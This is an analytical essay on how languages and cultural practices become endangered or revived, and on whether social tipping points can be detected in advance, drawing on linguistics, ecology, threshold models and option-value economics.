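Bromham, Dinnage and colleagues analysed 6,511 languages in *Global predictors of language endangerment and the future of linguistic diversity* (2021), and 37 per cent of them were losing first-language speakers or had none left. Of the 51 possible predictors of endangerment they tested, the number of first-language speakers was the best, but it isn't always reliable. Neko and Mato, in Papua New Guinea, are not considered endangered even though they have only hundreds of speakers. Domari is considered endangered despite having over a quarter of a million, because adults don't reliably pass it on.

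Languages that bordered on many others were less endangered on average, so contact with neighbours is not harmful in itself. More roads and more years of schooling were associated with greater endangerment. The researchers suggest that roads connect remote villages to towns where people work in a dominant language. National policies of teaching in minority languages made no detectable difference worldwide, possibly because countries apply them so unevenly. The best model explained 34 per cent of the variation. It used national averages for schooling and could not include past massacres or the punishment of children for speaking their language, so it is better at identifying endangered languages than at explaining why they are endangered.

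The projections rest on the simpler reasoning that a language spoken only by adults will lose its last first-language speaker within a lifetime unless somebody teaches it to children. Bromham and colleagues use speakers' ages to project that language loss will at least triple within 40 years, and that at least 1,500 languages will no longer be spoken by the end of the century. They call the losses already on their way "extinction debt", a term from ecology. They assume that nobody intervenes, but some communities already have.

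Papua New Guinea, which has about 840 languages, shows how a way of life can start to disappear without anyone rejecting it. Kik, Adamec and colleagues (2021), in *Language and ethnobiological skills decline precipitously in Papua New Guinea*, surveyed 6,190 secondary-school students. By the students' account, 91 per cent of their parents spoke an indigenous language fluently, but only 58 per cent of the students did. The students' fluency depended most on the language their family used at home, which in turn depended heavily on whether their parents shared a first language. When the parents did, 38 per cent of families used an indigenous language at home, compared with 16 per cent when they didn't. Most of the other families used Tok Pisin, a common language based on English. A couple who meet at boarding school and speak Tok Pisin to each other probably don't intend to stop passing on their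 own languages.

Students at these schools are more urban than most young people, and Kik and colleagues estimate that 74 per cent of all 18- to 20-year-olds are fluent. The population also nearly doubled in about 30 years, so an assessor who counted only fluent speakers would probably have seen their number rise.

### What goes with a language

The University of Zurich's *Language Extinction Triggers Loss of Unique Medicinal Knowledge* describes a 2021 study in which Rodrigo Cámara-Leret and Jordi Bascompte examined 12,495 medicinal uses of plants among speakers of 236 indigenous languages. More than 75 per cent of the uses were found in only one language. In North America and Amazonia, over 86 per cent of this unique knowledge was found in threatened languages, compared with 31 per cent in New Guinea. The knowledge was in more danger than the plants, since less than 5 per cent of the plant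 species were threatened.

Popular Science's *Indigenous languages hold the keys to medicinal forest libraries* explains that a plant use counted as unique if the sources attributed it to only one language. Some of these uses may be common among people botanists haven't asked. In *The forest of knowledge under global change*, Cámara-Leret, Roehrdanz and Bascompte (2026) found that half of Amazonia's indigenous groups are missing from the literature on plants. They estimate that losing the threatened languages would remove 26 per cent of the region's recorded plant knowledge, or 61 per cent if the reports that don't specify a language also came from threatened languages. Both figures assume that knowledge disappears with the language, which the researchers call a worst case.

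Commenters on Language Hat's *Knowledge of Medicinal Plants at Risk* disputed the assumption that when a language is lost, its speakers' knowledge of medicinal plants is lost too. One asked why a herbalist who spoke both Etruscan and Latin would have stopped teaching her cures when the young took up Latin, since she could have borrowed the Etruscan name for a plant or made up a Latin one. Another thought that a new clinic, or eviction from the forest, would end such knowledge whether or not people changed their language.

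The Papua New Guinea survey partly supports both sides. Students who could not name a plant in an indigenous language often knew uses for plants in Tok Pisin or English, so some knowledge does carry over into other languages. But that knowledge was much narrower. Of these uses, 80 per cent were medicinal, compared with 53 per cent of those that students gave in indigenous languages, which also covered house building, ceremonies and sorcery. Ten species dominated the cures, and only two of them were native to the country. However, many of the students with weak indigenous language skills had grown up in towns, so distance from the forest may explain part of the loss.

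### Why the smaller language loses

Abrams and Strogatz (2003), in *Modelling the dynamics of language death*, imagined a community in which everyone speaks either language X or language Y. Let x be the share who speak X, and let s, between 0 and 1, be the status of X, meaning the opportunities it brings. The status of Y is 1 − s. Then

dx/dt = c[(1 − x)xᵃs − x(1 − x)ᵃ(1 − s)]

The first term in the brackets is the flow of people from Y to X, and the second is the flow from X to Y. The constant c sets how fast people switch, and a determines how strongly a language's size attracts them. Abrams and Strogatz fitted the equation to data from 42 regions, on languages such as Welsh, Scottish Gaelic and Quechua, and found that a was about 1.31, with a standard deviation of 0.25.

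If a is above 1, being small is a disadvantage that feeds on itself. Suppose that both languages have equal status and 10 per cent of people speak X. With a at 1.31, about two people leave X for every one who joins. X then becomes smaller, the ratio gets worse, and eventually nobody speaks it. (If a were below 1, a rare language would attract more people than it lost, and both could survive.) Setting the two flows equal gives the status that X needs in order to grow:

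s > 1 / [1 + (x/(1 − x))ᵃ⁻¹]

| Share who speak the language | Status it needs in order to grow |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 |
| 30% | 0.57 |
| 10% | 0.66 |
| 1% | 0.81 |
| 0.1% | 0.89 |

A government can raise a language's status through schools, broadcasting and jobs. If it could raise the status only to 0.7, the language would pass the point of no return once fewer than about 6 per cent of people spoke it.

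Abrams and Strogatz found that a mixed society could be stable if somebody kept adjusting the status of the endangered language, and they cite Quebec's support for French as a policy that slowed a decline. Later versions of their model, reviewed in *Modeling the life and death of competing languages* (Seoane and Mira, 2017), let both languages survive in other ways. In one that includes geography, a minority language of slightly lower status died out when its speakers were scattered but won when they lived close together. Mountains or sea can preserve both languages by keeping their speakers apart. Another version adds a bilingual group, and if enough people who learn the second language keep the first, both languages can last even though their speakers mix.

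*Bayesian parametric estimation shows the effects of social prestige and bilingualism* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) fitted models with and without bilinguals to six cases of competition between two languages, two of them between French and English in Canada. In five of the six, people moved from the minority language to the majority one more slowly in the model with bilinguals. Because this compares two models of the same history, it doesn't show what would happen if a government promoted bilingualism. Bilingualism can also be a stage in the loss of a language. Kik and colleagues describe a shift in Papua New Guinea from speaking several indigenous languages, to speaking one alongside Tok Pisin, to speaking Tok Pisin alone.

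### What a revival has to work with

The basic model assumes that nobody will adopt a language that has no speakers, but Hebrew shows that having readers can be enough to revive a language. Jews had stopped raising children in Hebrew by about AD 400, but they still prayed, studied and wrote letters in it. When Eliezer Ben-Yehuda and others began to promote it as a spoken language in Palestine in the 1880s, many Jewish men could already read it. The settlers also had no other language in common, and their schools began to teach in Hebrew. Millions of people now speak it from birth.

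Ned Maddrell, the last native speaker of Manx, the Gaelic language of the Isle of Man, died in 1974. Enthusiasts had learned Manx from him and other elderly speakers and recorded their speech. A primary school that teaches in Manx opened in 2001, and about 2,000 of the island's 84,000 people now report some knowledge of the language.

The Wampanoag of Massachusetts had no recordings of their language, and its last fluent speakers died in the nineteenth century. But they had a Bible printed in the language in 1663, along with deeds and letters written by Wampanoag people. From the 1990s, Jessie Little Doe Baird, a Wampanoag woman who trained as a linguist, used these texts and related languages to reconstruct the grammar and pronunciation. Her daughter became the first native speaker in more than a century.

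All three languages were well documented, and people badly wanted them back. Only Hebrew also met a practical need, which may be why Hebrew spread so much further. Everyone on the Isle of Man and in Massachusetts could already use English. Because all three revivals succeeded, they can show which conditions a revival doesn't need, but not how often revivals succeed.

Revived Hebrew was also partly new. It has taken so much from Yiddish and other European languages that some linguists call it a hybrid. Where a language is still spoken but weak, learners may already be changing it. *Language and Cognition in Gaelic-English Young Adult Bilingual Speakers* notes that children learning Scottish Gaelic may hear less varied speech than earlier generations did, some of it from adults who learned Gaelic as a second language.

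Lear describes a Crow example in the University of Notre Dame's *Radical Hope Retrospective*. About a century after the old life ended, Nina Sanders became the first Crow curator of an exhibition at the Field Museum in Chicago, after a year of struggle over how to present it. At the celebration, a tribal leader told her she had counted coups that day. Lear agreed, though he thinks no one in the old warrior culture could have understood her work that way.

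This was a successor to the practice. It may well be better than the original, since few people want to bring back scalping. But people can't learn from a successor how good the original was as a way to live, which is what Mill wanted his experiments to show. An assessor who reports a revival should say whether people have revived the original practice or created a successor.

### When people leave by choice

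If the members of a culture leave it freely, perhaps nobody should regret its end. In 1992 the phonetician Peter Ladefoged described a speaker of Dahalo, a dying language in Kenya, who was proud that his sons had been to school and spoke only Swahili. Ladefoged asked who he was to say that the man was wrong. Mill, despite his interest in experiments in living, thought that Bretons and Basques gained by being absorbed into French civilisation. A commenter on Language Hat disliked the argument that cultures should be preserved for the medicines they might provide, because it values other people's cultures by their usefulness to us.

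Taylor thinks that people in rich countries underestimate how much people lose when their way of life ends. A violinist who can no longer perform may still have a family, a church or another trade, whereas a Crow man's honour, religion and role as a father were all tied to war. People who take pride in reinventing themselves can easily believe they are doing others a favour by breaking up such a life. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the Crow were set free, but a weaker one to the Dahalo speaker, who knew both lives and preferred the new one for his sons.

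Even if everyone who leaves does so freely, those who want to stay may lose their choice. Suppose a village school teaches in the local language, has 24 pupils and needs 20 to stay open. Five families with one child each move to the city for good reasons. The school closes, and the other 19 children have to attend one that teaches in the national language. The five families did nothing wrong, but it would be misleading to say the village gave up its language by choice.

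An assessor should therefore ask separately whether the people who left had a decent alternative, and whether those who want to stay are still able to. Forcing families to stay would be a bad remedy, but paying to keep a school open for 19 pupils restricts nobody. The parents also may not have to choose between their language and a good education. Bromham and colleagues cite research that children who learn partly in their first language typically do better at school, without falling behind in the national language.

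The claim of those who stay has limits, since nobody else is obliged to stay with them. Their children haven't chosen the old life either. A community that keeps this life available to the parents by preventing their children from learning anything else takes away the children's chance to live differently.

### Whether one world culture could correct its mistakes

Mill wanted variety so that people could compare ways of life and choose. Hanson thinks variety also helped even when nobody made such comparisons, because cultures with harmful habits tended to shrink or die. In *Our Big Oops*, published on Overcoming Bias, he argues that this process has broken down. Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures merged into a few hundred national ones, and then into one dominant elite culture. Health, wealth and peace now keep almost any culture alive. Admired activists also push for big changes that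 are mostly unrelated to whether a culture can sustain itself. His best-known example of the result is falling birth rates.

An equation that the geneticist George Price devised for biology shows what the argument depends on. If z is some trait of a culture and w is the factor by which the culture grows in a generation, the average of z changes by

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

The first term is selection between cultures, and the second is change within them, through drift or reform. Suppose half the world's people belong to cultures that have a useful custom and grow by 10 per cent, while the other half belong to cultures that lack it and shrink by 10 per cent. Selection raises the custom's share from 50 to 55 per cent. If every culture has the custom, or if all grow at the same rate, the first term is zero. So preserving many cultures would not be enough to restore the old correction,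 as a commenter on Overcoming Bias pointed out.

Another commenter on Overcoming Bias doubted that all cultures are merging. Birth rates partly support this doubt, because groups such as the Amish have many children and are growing fast. Hanson expects such groups might eventually replace the mainstream. He would count this as a correction, but people in the mainstream would hardly agree.

A more serious objection is that selection favours whatever helps a culture spread, which in the past included conquest and slavery. A change can therefore be bad for a culture's growth and good for the people in it. People can also correct mistakes without waiting for a culture to die. They were able to take lead out of petrol, for example, because they agreed that poisoning children was bad. Argument works less well when a change has altered the standard by which people judge it. In that case, a community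 that still lives by the old standard may be the best evidence available. Hanson's stronger claim, that a merged culture will drift towards disaster, needs more support than he gives it.

### What to count

An assessor should check how old the practitioners are before counting them. Suppose a language's fluent speakers are spread evenly between ages 30 and 90 in 2026, no child is learning it, and everyone lives to 90.

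| What fluent speakers can still do | Until the youngest is | Year | Speakers left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise their own children in it | 45 | 2041 | 75% |
| Teach it every day | 75 | 2071 | 25% |
| Answer questions about it | 90 | 2086 | None |

The easiest way to revive the language disappears while three-quarters of its speakers are still alive. After 2086 the community could only revive it from records, as the Wampanoag did, and only if it had kept good enough ones.

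The number of learners is of little use unless the assessor also knows how well they learn. Miller (2024), in *Saved from extinction?*, reported that te reo Māori, the indigenous language of New Zealand, could be on a path to recovery, four years after experts had warned that it was heading for extinction. According to Victoria University of Wellington's *A 2040 vision for te reo Māori* (2025), his later modelling shows more people with basic Māori, but the number of fluent speakers does not seem to be growing as quickly. In the 2023 census, 4.3 per cent of New Zealanders could hold a conversation in Māori, while in a 2021 survey, 7.9 per cent said they spoke it at least fairly well. An assessor should therefore choose one measure and keep to it, and count children who learn at home separately.

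Records of a way of life preserve its words better than its skills. *Nine Centuries, Seven Words* found that people in southern Italian villages with a minority dialect first stopped gathering wild plants, then forgot how to prepare them, and remembered the names longest. A long list of plant names may describe a practice that has already ended. The study suggests counting the plants that people can still name but no longer use.

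A community can also test its records while practitioners are alive. It could give a learner only the films and written instructions for building a boat, have her build one, and ask an old boatbuilder to inspect it. If the boat leaks, he may be able to point out something he had never thought to mention, such as how the wood should sound when she taps it. After he dies, a learner whose boat leaks might never find out why.

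## Testing whether a threshold can be seen in advance

The ages of a language's remaining speakers show roughly when the last of them will die, but nothing comparable shows when a society will reach a threshold. In the two-state equation, dx/dt = h + x − x³, the outside pressure h can rise more than halfway to the threshold while the society's position x barely moves, so an opinion survey would show little change. Ecologists have therefore looked for a better sign in how quickly a system recovers from small shocks.

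### Recovery slows near a threshold

Suppose a scandal makes people briefly doubt the old norm and pushes x a small distance y from its resting place, x*. The distance then shrinks according to

dy/dt = −(3x*² − 1)y

so the recovery rate is 3x*² − 1. Without outside pressure, x* is −1 and the rate is 2. At h = 0.3, x* is about −0.79 and the rate is 0.86. At the threshold the rate reaches zero, and nothing pulls the society back any more. Ecologists call this critical slowing down.

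Researchers can measure the recovery rate without waiting for a scandal, because small shocks arrive all the time. If each shock fades slowly, much of last year's shock remains in this year's position, which raises the correlation between one year and the next (the autocorrelation). Shocks also accumulate, which raises the variance. For small random shocks of constant size and a recovery rate r, the autocorrelation between observations one time unit apart is e⁻ʳ, and the variance is proportional to 1/r.

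| Outside pressure h | Recovery rate | Autocorrelation | Variance compared with h = 0 | Single shock that would tip the society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.14 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 1.32 | 0.27 | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| 0.3 | 0.86 | 0.42 | 2.3 | 0.45 |
| 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.83 | 10.5 | 0.11 |

Variance becomes a strong warning signal only near the threshold, when it is least useful. At h = 0.3, the pressure is more than three-quarters of the way to the threshold at 0.385, and the variance has only about doubled. By h = 0.38, the variance is ten times its original size, but a shock of 0.11 is now enough to tip the society, and ordinary fluctuations might already have done so.

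### Changes that give no warning

A change that hardens gradually doesn't involve the loss of a stable state, so there is no reason to expect its fluctuations to grow, and they may even shrink. In a Polya urn with 9 red balls and 3 blue ones, each draw typically moves the share of red by about 3 percentage points. With 90 red and 30 blue, it typically moves by about 0.4 points. Similarly, opinion becomes steadier as a society loses its ability to change its mind, so an official who watched only for growing fluctuations would be falsely reassured.

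A society can also cross a threshold while it still recovers quickly. Even with no outside pressure, one shock slightly larger than 1 carries x past the balancing point at 0, and the society settles at the new norm. A war or an epidemic might do this, and the fluctuations beforehand would look normal. A very fast rise in pressure also gives little warning, because the society passes the threshold before anyone has watched it recover from more than a few shocks.

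For values, the commonest obstacle is probably a shortage of data. Suppose that a time unit is a year, and that researchers survey people annually to tell an autocorrelation of 0.14 from one of 0.42. The standard error of an autocorrelation ρ calculated from n observations is roughly

√((1 − ρ²)/n)

With 20 surveys from before the pressure rose and 20 from afterwards, the expected difference is about as large as its own standard error, so chance could easily hide it or produce one like it. To make the difference twice its standard error, researchers would need about 86 surveys from each period, or 172 years of annual data. Few surveys of moral opinion go back even half that far.

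### What happened in lakes

Shallow lakes are the classic case of a threshold in nature. As nutrients wash in, a clear lake can turn turbid, and it may stay turbid even after the nutrients fall back to their earlier level. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* describes two successes in detecting early warning signs in lakes. Wang and colleagues found evidence in sediment that a lake had switched back and forth between clear and turbid for years before it turned turbid for good. Carpenter and colleagues gradually increased predation by fish-eating fish in a Wisconsin lake, and saw variance and autocorrelation rise as the lake approached its threshold. But both groups knew where to look, because Wang's group already knew that its lake had tipped and Carpenter's group was causing the change itself.

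Gsell and colleagues (2016) tested four common early-warning indicators on five freshwater ecosystems that had undergone sudden, lasting changes. Some gave warnings several years ahead, but the indicators often gave conflicting results. The researchers needed to know what drove the change in each ecosystem to choose what to measure.

O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, tested the indicators on stable ecosystems as well as ones that changed, which made it possible to measure how often they give false alarms. They used long records of plant and animal plankton from nine lakes, and first checked which changes looked like real threshold crossings, with an abrupt shift, two distinct states and signs of hysteresis. Only four of the 18 plankton groups qualified. In Lake Washington the plant plankton seemed to have crossed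 a threshold, while the animal plankton had changed abruptly in some other way, so an observer who followed only one of them would have misjudged the lake.

O'Brien's team prepared the data in whatever way worked best for the lakes that tipped, which favoured the warning signals, but most methods still did no better than chance. The best method combined records of several kinds of plankton and was right with a probability of 0.71 on yearly data (uncertainty range 0.47 to 0.87). A machine-learning model correctly classified 92 per cent of the monthly records that were heading for a threshold, but only 20 per cent of those that weren't. A version trained on rescaled data correctly classified 12 per cent of the records heading for a threshold and 77 per cent of the others. The team had not adjusted either version to lakes, which may explain the poor results, but someone watching a society's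 values couldn't make such an adjustment, because they would have no earlier examples of that society tipping.

Most ecosystems may have no threshold to find. *Thresholds for ecological responses to global change do not emerge from empirical data* (Hillebrand, Donohue and colleagues, 2020) combined 36 meta-analyses containing 4,601 measured effects of pressures such as warming, fertiliser and fishing. In 23 of the 36, the response changed as the pressure grew. Only three fit a threshold pattern, including one on the effect of warming on corals, and none had outcomes that fell into two separate clusters.

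This is weaker evidence against thresholds than it may seem. When Hillebrand and colleagues tested their methods on artificial data, they detected thresholds easily if there was no random variation, but modest variation was enough to hide them. Different ecosystems may also have thresholds in different places, which makes the thresholds harder to detect when researchers pool results across experiments. Other ecologists still think the evidence for thresholds in particular ecosystems is good. For anyone trying to prevent a loss, though, a threshold that exists but can't be located is worse than no threshold, because the danger remains and they can't tell when to act.

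In idw's *Are tipping points suitable concepts for developing environmental policies?* (2020), Hillebrand warns against waiting for a clear tipping point, because small changes add up in the meantime and shift the baseline. He would prefer that scientists and officials monitor the size and duration of random fluctuations instead. The warning signals are based on much the same measurements, but he treats them as a reason for caution now, not as a forecast.

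### A riot that depends on one person

Thresholds are harder to see in advance in societies than in lakes, because people watch one another before deciding what to do. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each has a joining number, which is how many others must be rioting before he joins in. (Granovetter calls this a threshold, but it belongs to a person and not to the crowd.) One person has a joining number of 0, another has 1, and so on up to 99. The person with 0 breaks a window, the person with 1 joins him, then the person with 2, until all 100 are rioting.

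If the person who would join after one other rioter is replaced by somebody who would join only after two, the first man breaks his window and nobody follows. The average number of rioters a person in the crowd needs to see before joining has risen from 49.50 to 49.51. No survey could detect that difference, yet Granovetter thought newspapers would describe the original crowd as radicals and the changed one as solid citizens watching a lunatic.

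The example is artificial, but its lesson doesn't depend on such a neat row of numbers. If F(r) is the share of people whose joining number is no more than r, and r(t) is the share rioting at time t, then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

and the riot stops growing where F(r) = r. Granovetter let the joining numbers follow a bell curve with an average of 25 and varied only how widely they spread. As the standard deviation rose towards 12.2, the final number of rioters crept up to about six. Just beyond 12.2 it jumped to nearly 100. As in the two-state equation, the lower resting place had vanished, although the average person was exactly as willing to riot as before.

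Chance also affects how large a riot grows. Granovetter imagined a large city where every joining number from 0 to 99 is equally common, and crowds of 100 that gather at random. In 37 per cent of these crowds nobody is willing to start, and in another 14 per cent one person starts but nobody follows. So about half the crowds produce at most one rioter, while others from the same city may riot on a large scale.

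Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, found that large groups may be easier to predict than this suggests. Real people don't follow a joining number exactly, so the researchers gave each simulated person a small chance of acting against it, about 3 per cent on average. At Granovetter's critical spread, only a quarter of crowds reached almost full participation when everyone followed their number exactly. With the added randomness, all of them did, because someone eventually filled each gap in the chain. Groups of ten remained hard to predict, while groups of 1,000 reached full participation faster than groups of 100.

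This counts against the idea that the values of a whole country depend on one person. But Macy and Evtushenko also found that groups with too few people willing to start, which seemed certain to stay quiet, sometimes erupted because a few people acted out of character. Even where the outcome was predictable, the prediction relied on knowing how the joining numbers were spread.

### Opinions that people hide

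People often have good reasons to conceal the information that would reveal a threshold in advance. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, argued that a widely hated government can still have almost everyone's public support, because each person who dislikes it is afraid to say so while the opposition looks weak. He calls hiding one's views in this way preference falsification. In September 1977, the CIA judged the Shah of Iran to be very secure, but sixteen months later he had fled. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, privately told associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. Three days before the Russian monarchy fell in 1917, the British ambassador in Petrograd reported "some disorders" but "nothing serious".

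In Kuran's model, people weigh the rewards of siding with the stronger party against the discomfort of misrepresenting what they think. He compares several societies that look equally calm because nobody openly supports the opposition. In one, expected support for the opposition would have to jump above 50 per cent to start a revolution, which would raise actual support to 80 per cent. In another, a jump above 20 per cent would raise actual support to 100 per cent. Kuran subtracts the required jump from the final change in support to get "revolutionary potential", which is 0.3 in the first society and 0.8 in the second.

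Critical slowing down would help little here, because while nobody dissents in public, public dissent has no fluctuations whose variance could be calculated. An anonymous poll could reveal private opinions, but Kuran notes that individuals rarely have a reason to pay for one, since most of the benefit would go to others. A government that feared the results might also forbid the poll. Later in the year Kuran published this, the collapse of communist rule in Eastern Europe again surprised almost everyone.

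Revolutions also distort the evidence needed to test a warning sign. Once a regime has fallen, people exaggerate how early they turned against it, and historians find long-standing grievances that seem to make the outcome inevitable, though many regimes with similar grievances survived. A fair test would have to use only records made beforehand and include countries that had no revolution, as O'Brien's team included lakes that stayed the same.

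Kuran wrote about sudden revolutions, but his argument also matters for slow changes. An old norm that nobody defends in public may still have many private supporters. If so, the change away from it is easier to reverse than it looks. Kuran told Yascha Mounk in an interview that people who hide their preferences don't like doing it. This hidden support probably won't last for generations, however, because children mostly hear what adults are willing to say.

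### Where tipping was predictable

Researchers have produced and predicted social tipping in laboratories. Psych Safety's *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* describes a 2018 experiment by Centola, Becker, Brackbill and Baronchelli. Online groups settled on an arbitrary convention, which people kept only because they wanted to match one another. The researchers then added a committed minority that always used a different one. Small minorities had no lasting effect, but when the minority reached about a quarter of the group, the whole group switched. Atlas of Science's *The 25 percent tipping point for social change* notes that standard economic theory implied a threshold of 51 per cent, and that dozens of mathematical theories had each given a different figure.

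The one-quarter figure is specific to this set-up, where nobody cared which convention won. People who think a norm is right, or whose jobs depend on it, will probably be harder to persuade.

*Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2021) reports experiments that more closely resemble gradual value change. In the experimental societies, people's preferences moved slowly away from an established norm. Participants lost money when their choice differed from their partner's, and lost more if the choice was unusual. A model like Granovetter's correctly predicted whether the norm would change in 96 per cent of the societies. When participants set the penalty for non-conformity themselves, they set it too high and so kept norms that had become bad for them.

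These predictions were possible because the researchers knew almost everything that people in a real society hide. They had set the preferences and the penalties, and they could run the same situation with many separate groups. Their column *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change* explains that data from outside the laboratory aren't enough to identify a model that predicts tipping. It is hard even to know whether people still support an existing norm. The 96 per cent is therefore good evidence about how tipping works, but not evidence that anyone can forecast it in a country.

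Testing a norm by trying to change it is also risky when people's preferences are unknown. In the model described in *Tipping pro-environmental norm diffusion at scale* (2021), the same intervention can tip a population into a new norm, do almost nothing or cause a backlash, depending on how burdensome the new behaviour is and how people feel about doing more or less than others. Good reasons for a change may not be enough to bring it about either. *A research agenda for the study of social norm change* points out that going first is often a burden even when people share those reasons.

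Populations of AI models might be an exception, because a developer can restart them repeatedly. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), language models that interacted repeatedly settled on shared conventions. The group could come to favour one convention even when its members showed no preference when tested alone. This bias arose as the models built up different memories of their interactions. Testing single models would miss it, but a developer could detect it by running the whole group many times and counting how often it settled on each convention. The developer could also add a growing minority that used another convention, to find how large the minority had to be before the group switched. The result would be less reliable once real users joined, because they can't be restarted.

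### How many warnings would be real

Even a fairly accurate test gives mostly false alarms when few changes are near a threshold. Suppose a government monitors 200 gradual changes, of which 10 are near a threshold. If the test gives a warning for 80 per cent of those 10 and 20 per cent of the other 190, it gives 8 correct warnings and 38 false alarms.

| | Near a threshold | Not near one | Total |
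|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 8 | 38 | 46 |
| No warning | 2 | 152 | 154 |

Only 8 of the 46 warnings are real, or about 17 per cent. Officials who treated every warning as an emergency would be wrong about five times out of six, and people would soon stop listening to them. If only two of the 200 changes were near a threshold, rather than ten, the share of real warnings would fall to about 4 per cent. In practice, nobody knows whether the number is two or ten.

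The test is still useful for deciding where to look more closely. A warning raises the probability of a nearby threshold from 5 to 17 per cent, and the absence of one lowers it to 1.3 per cent. The machine-learning model that O'Brien's team tried on lakes would be much less informative. At its rates for monthly data, only 9 of about 161 warnings would be real, or about 6 per cent, which is hardly better than the 5 per cent expected from picking changes at random.

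A second test with the same accuracy would help if its errors were independent of the first test's. Of the 46 changes with a warning, it would give another warning for about 14, including 6 of the 8 dangerous ones, so nearly half of the double warnings would be correct. But officials who waited for both warnings would miss about 4 of the 10 dangerous changes. Two indicators calculated from the same survey are also not independent. If the survey's sample shrinks, for example, the apparent variance rises even if nobody's opinion changes, and every indicator that relies on variance is likely to be wrong at the same time.

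### What to monitor when nobody can find the threshold

Recovery from real disturbances is the most useful thing to measure, since it doesn't require a long series of surveys. Suppose an epidemic stops a town's public meetings for a year. Attendance falls from 600 to 400, and is back to 550 a year after they resume. Twenty years later, another closure reduces attendance from 500 to 300, and it recovers only to 350 after a year. The town makes up three-quarters of its loss the first time and a quarter the second, so its recovery rate in the equation falls from 1.39 a year to 0.29.

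This could mean that the town is close to a threshold, that the custom has been weakening steadily, or that people now have a better way to meet. The measurement can't show which explanation is right, but in each case the old custom is harder to restore, and anyone trying to keep it needs to know that. O'Brien and colleagues similarly recommend measures of stability for lakes that are informative whether or not a threshold exists.

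Anonymous surveys could add information that public behaviour conceals. Researchers should ask people what they privately prefer, what they think others prefer, and how many others would have to act before they did. They should publish the full distribution of answers, because Granovetter's bell curve shows that the average is not enough. They should also record the penalties for dissent, such as lost jobs or customers, because the experiments by Andreoni and colleagues suggest that a heavy penalty can keep a norm in place after most people would be better off without it. People may be able to bring back an old norm if private support for it is high and the penalties for defending it are falling, but reducing those penalties will achieve little if private support has gone too.

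For gradual hardening, it is better to track the reversal cost directly and compare it with a named group's means. If a charity can raise three times what it would cost to restore a custom, and that ratio falls by 10 per cent a year, the charity will no longer be able to afford the restoration after a little over ten years. This estimate doesn't require locating a threshold, but if there is one before then, the charity will have less time.

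## Deciding what to pay to keep a change reversible

A charity might expect that in ten years it will no longer be able to restore a custom. It has to decide now whether to spend anything on keeping the custom alive, even though the custom may turn out not to be worth the money. Economists' method for such choices works reasonably well for decisions about forests, but less well when a change might alter the people who will judge it.

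### What waiting is worth

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to log a redwood forest. Loggers who wait can still cut the forest down next year if it turns out to be worth little, but nobody can restore it if they cut it down now and it turns out to be valuable. Waiting is therefore worth something, provided people learn more in the meantime. OECD's *Quasi-option value* defines the term as the gain from waiting, compared with the best choice people could commit to today.

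Suppose that a country is thinking of replacing its family mediators with an AI system. In the first year this saves court time worth 10. After that, people either settle their quarrels better, which is worth 50, or lose the habit of working things out themselves, which costs 60. The good result has a probability of 0.6, and the human mediators will not come back. Adopting the system now has an expected value of

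10 + 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 60 = 16

If the country waits a year, it gives up the 10. But suppose it learns from a neighbour's experience which result to expect, and adopts the system only if the result is good. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 50 = 30, and the quasi-option value is 14.

The country might also wait and learn nothing. Adopting the system a year late would then be worth only 6 on average. If the chance of learning is q, waiting is worth 30q + 6(1 − q), which is more than 16 only if q is above about 42 per cent. Below that, the country should adopt the system now, even though it can't go back.

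Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, measure something slightly different, the gain from learning for a country that has already decided to wait. Here that gain is 30 − 6, or 24, and the country should wait if it exceeds the 10 given up by waiting. They apply the idea to a perennial wild relative of maize that grows in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico, and resists several viruses. Using partly invented figures, they estimate the expected future benefits of developing its habitat at $3.1 billion and of preserving it at only $0.8 billion. The option value was still $328 million, so developers would have had to show at least that much extra benefit in the first period.

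Quasi-option value isn't always so important. The OECD chapter describes a study of forests in Costa Rica in which it mattered much less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as what the forests were worth to the rest of the world.

The mediation example assumes that nobody can reverse the change. If the country could undo it at a cost of c as soon as the bad result appeared, adopting now would be worth 40 − 0.4c, which beats waiting if c is below 25. A safeguard that lowered c to 10 would make adopting now worth 36, so the country should pay up to 6 for it rather than wait. If the country had to decide at once, it should pay up to 20.

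### When the change alters the judge

All these figures depend on the same judge valuing the results before and after the change. People who grew up with AI mediators might find it crude to argue things out in person, and count the supposedly bad result as a gain of 20. A religious minority might think neighbours have a duty to make peace face to face, and count the good result as 10 and the bad one as −100.

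| Who judges | Adopt now | Wait, and adopt only if the result is good | Never adopt |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with present values | 16 | 30 | 0 |
| People who grew up with the system | 48 | 30 | 0 |
| The religious minority | −24 | 6 | 0 |

Today's voters can judge a change only by their present values, but people in the past who judged by their own values would have ruled out many changes that most people now consider progress. Most Englishmen in 1750 would have given a large negative number to ending a husband's legal authority over his wife.

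Judging by later values allows for the possibility that people learn something. But in this example the later judges approve because the change has formed them, and they would approve of the bad result too. If the country instead waits and then rejects the system, its citizens' grandchildren will probably keep something like the present values and be glad it waited. Each path can produce people who approve of it, so appealing to later values doesn't settle which path to take.

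The country could instead look for a choice that several value systems would accept. Here all three groups prefer waiting to never adopting the system, although the people who grew up with it would have liked to adopt it sooner. This method doesn't require adding the rows together, which would make no sense without a common unit. But the result depends on which groups are on the list, and a group that gave every change a value of −1,000 could block them all. The method is therefore more useful for finding out who would object, and why, than as a rule for deciding.

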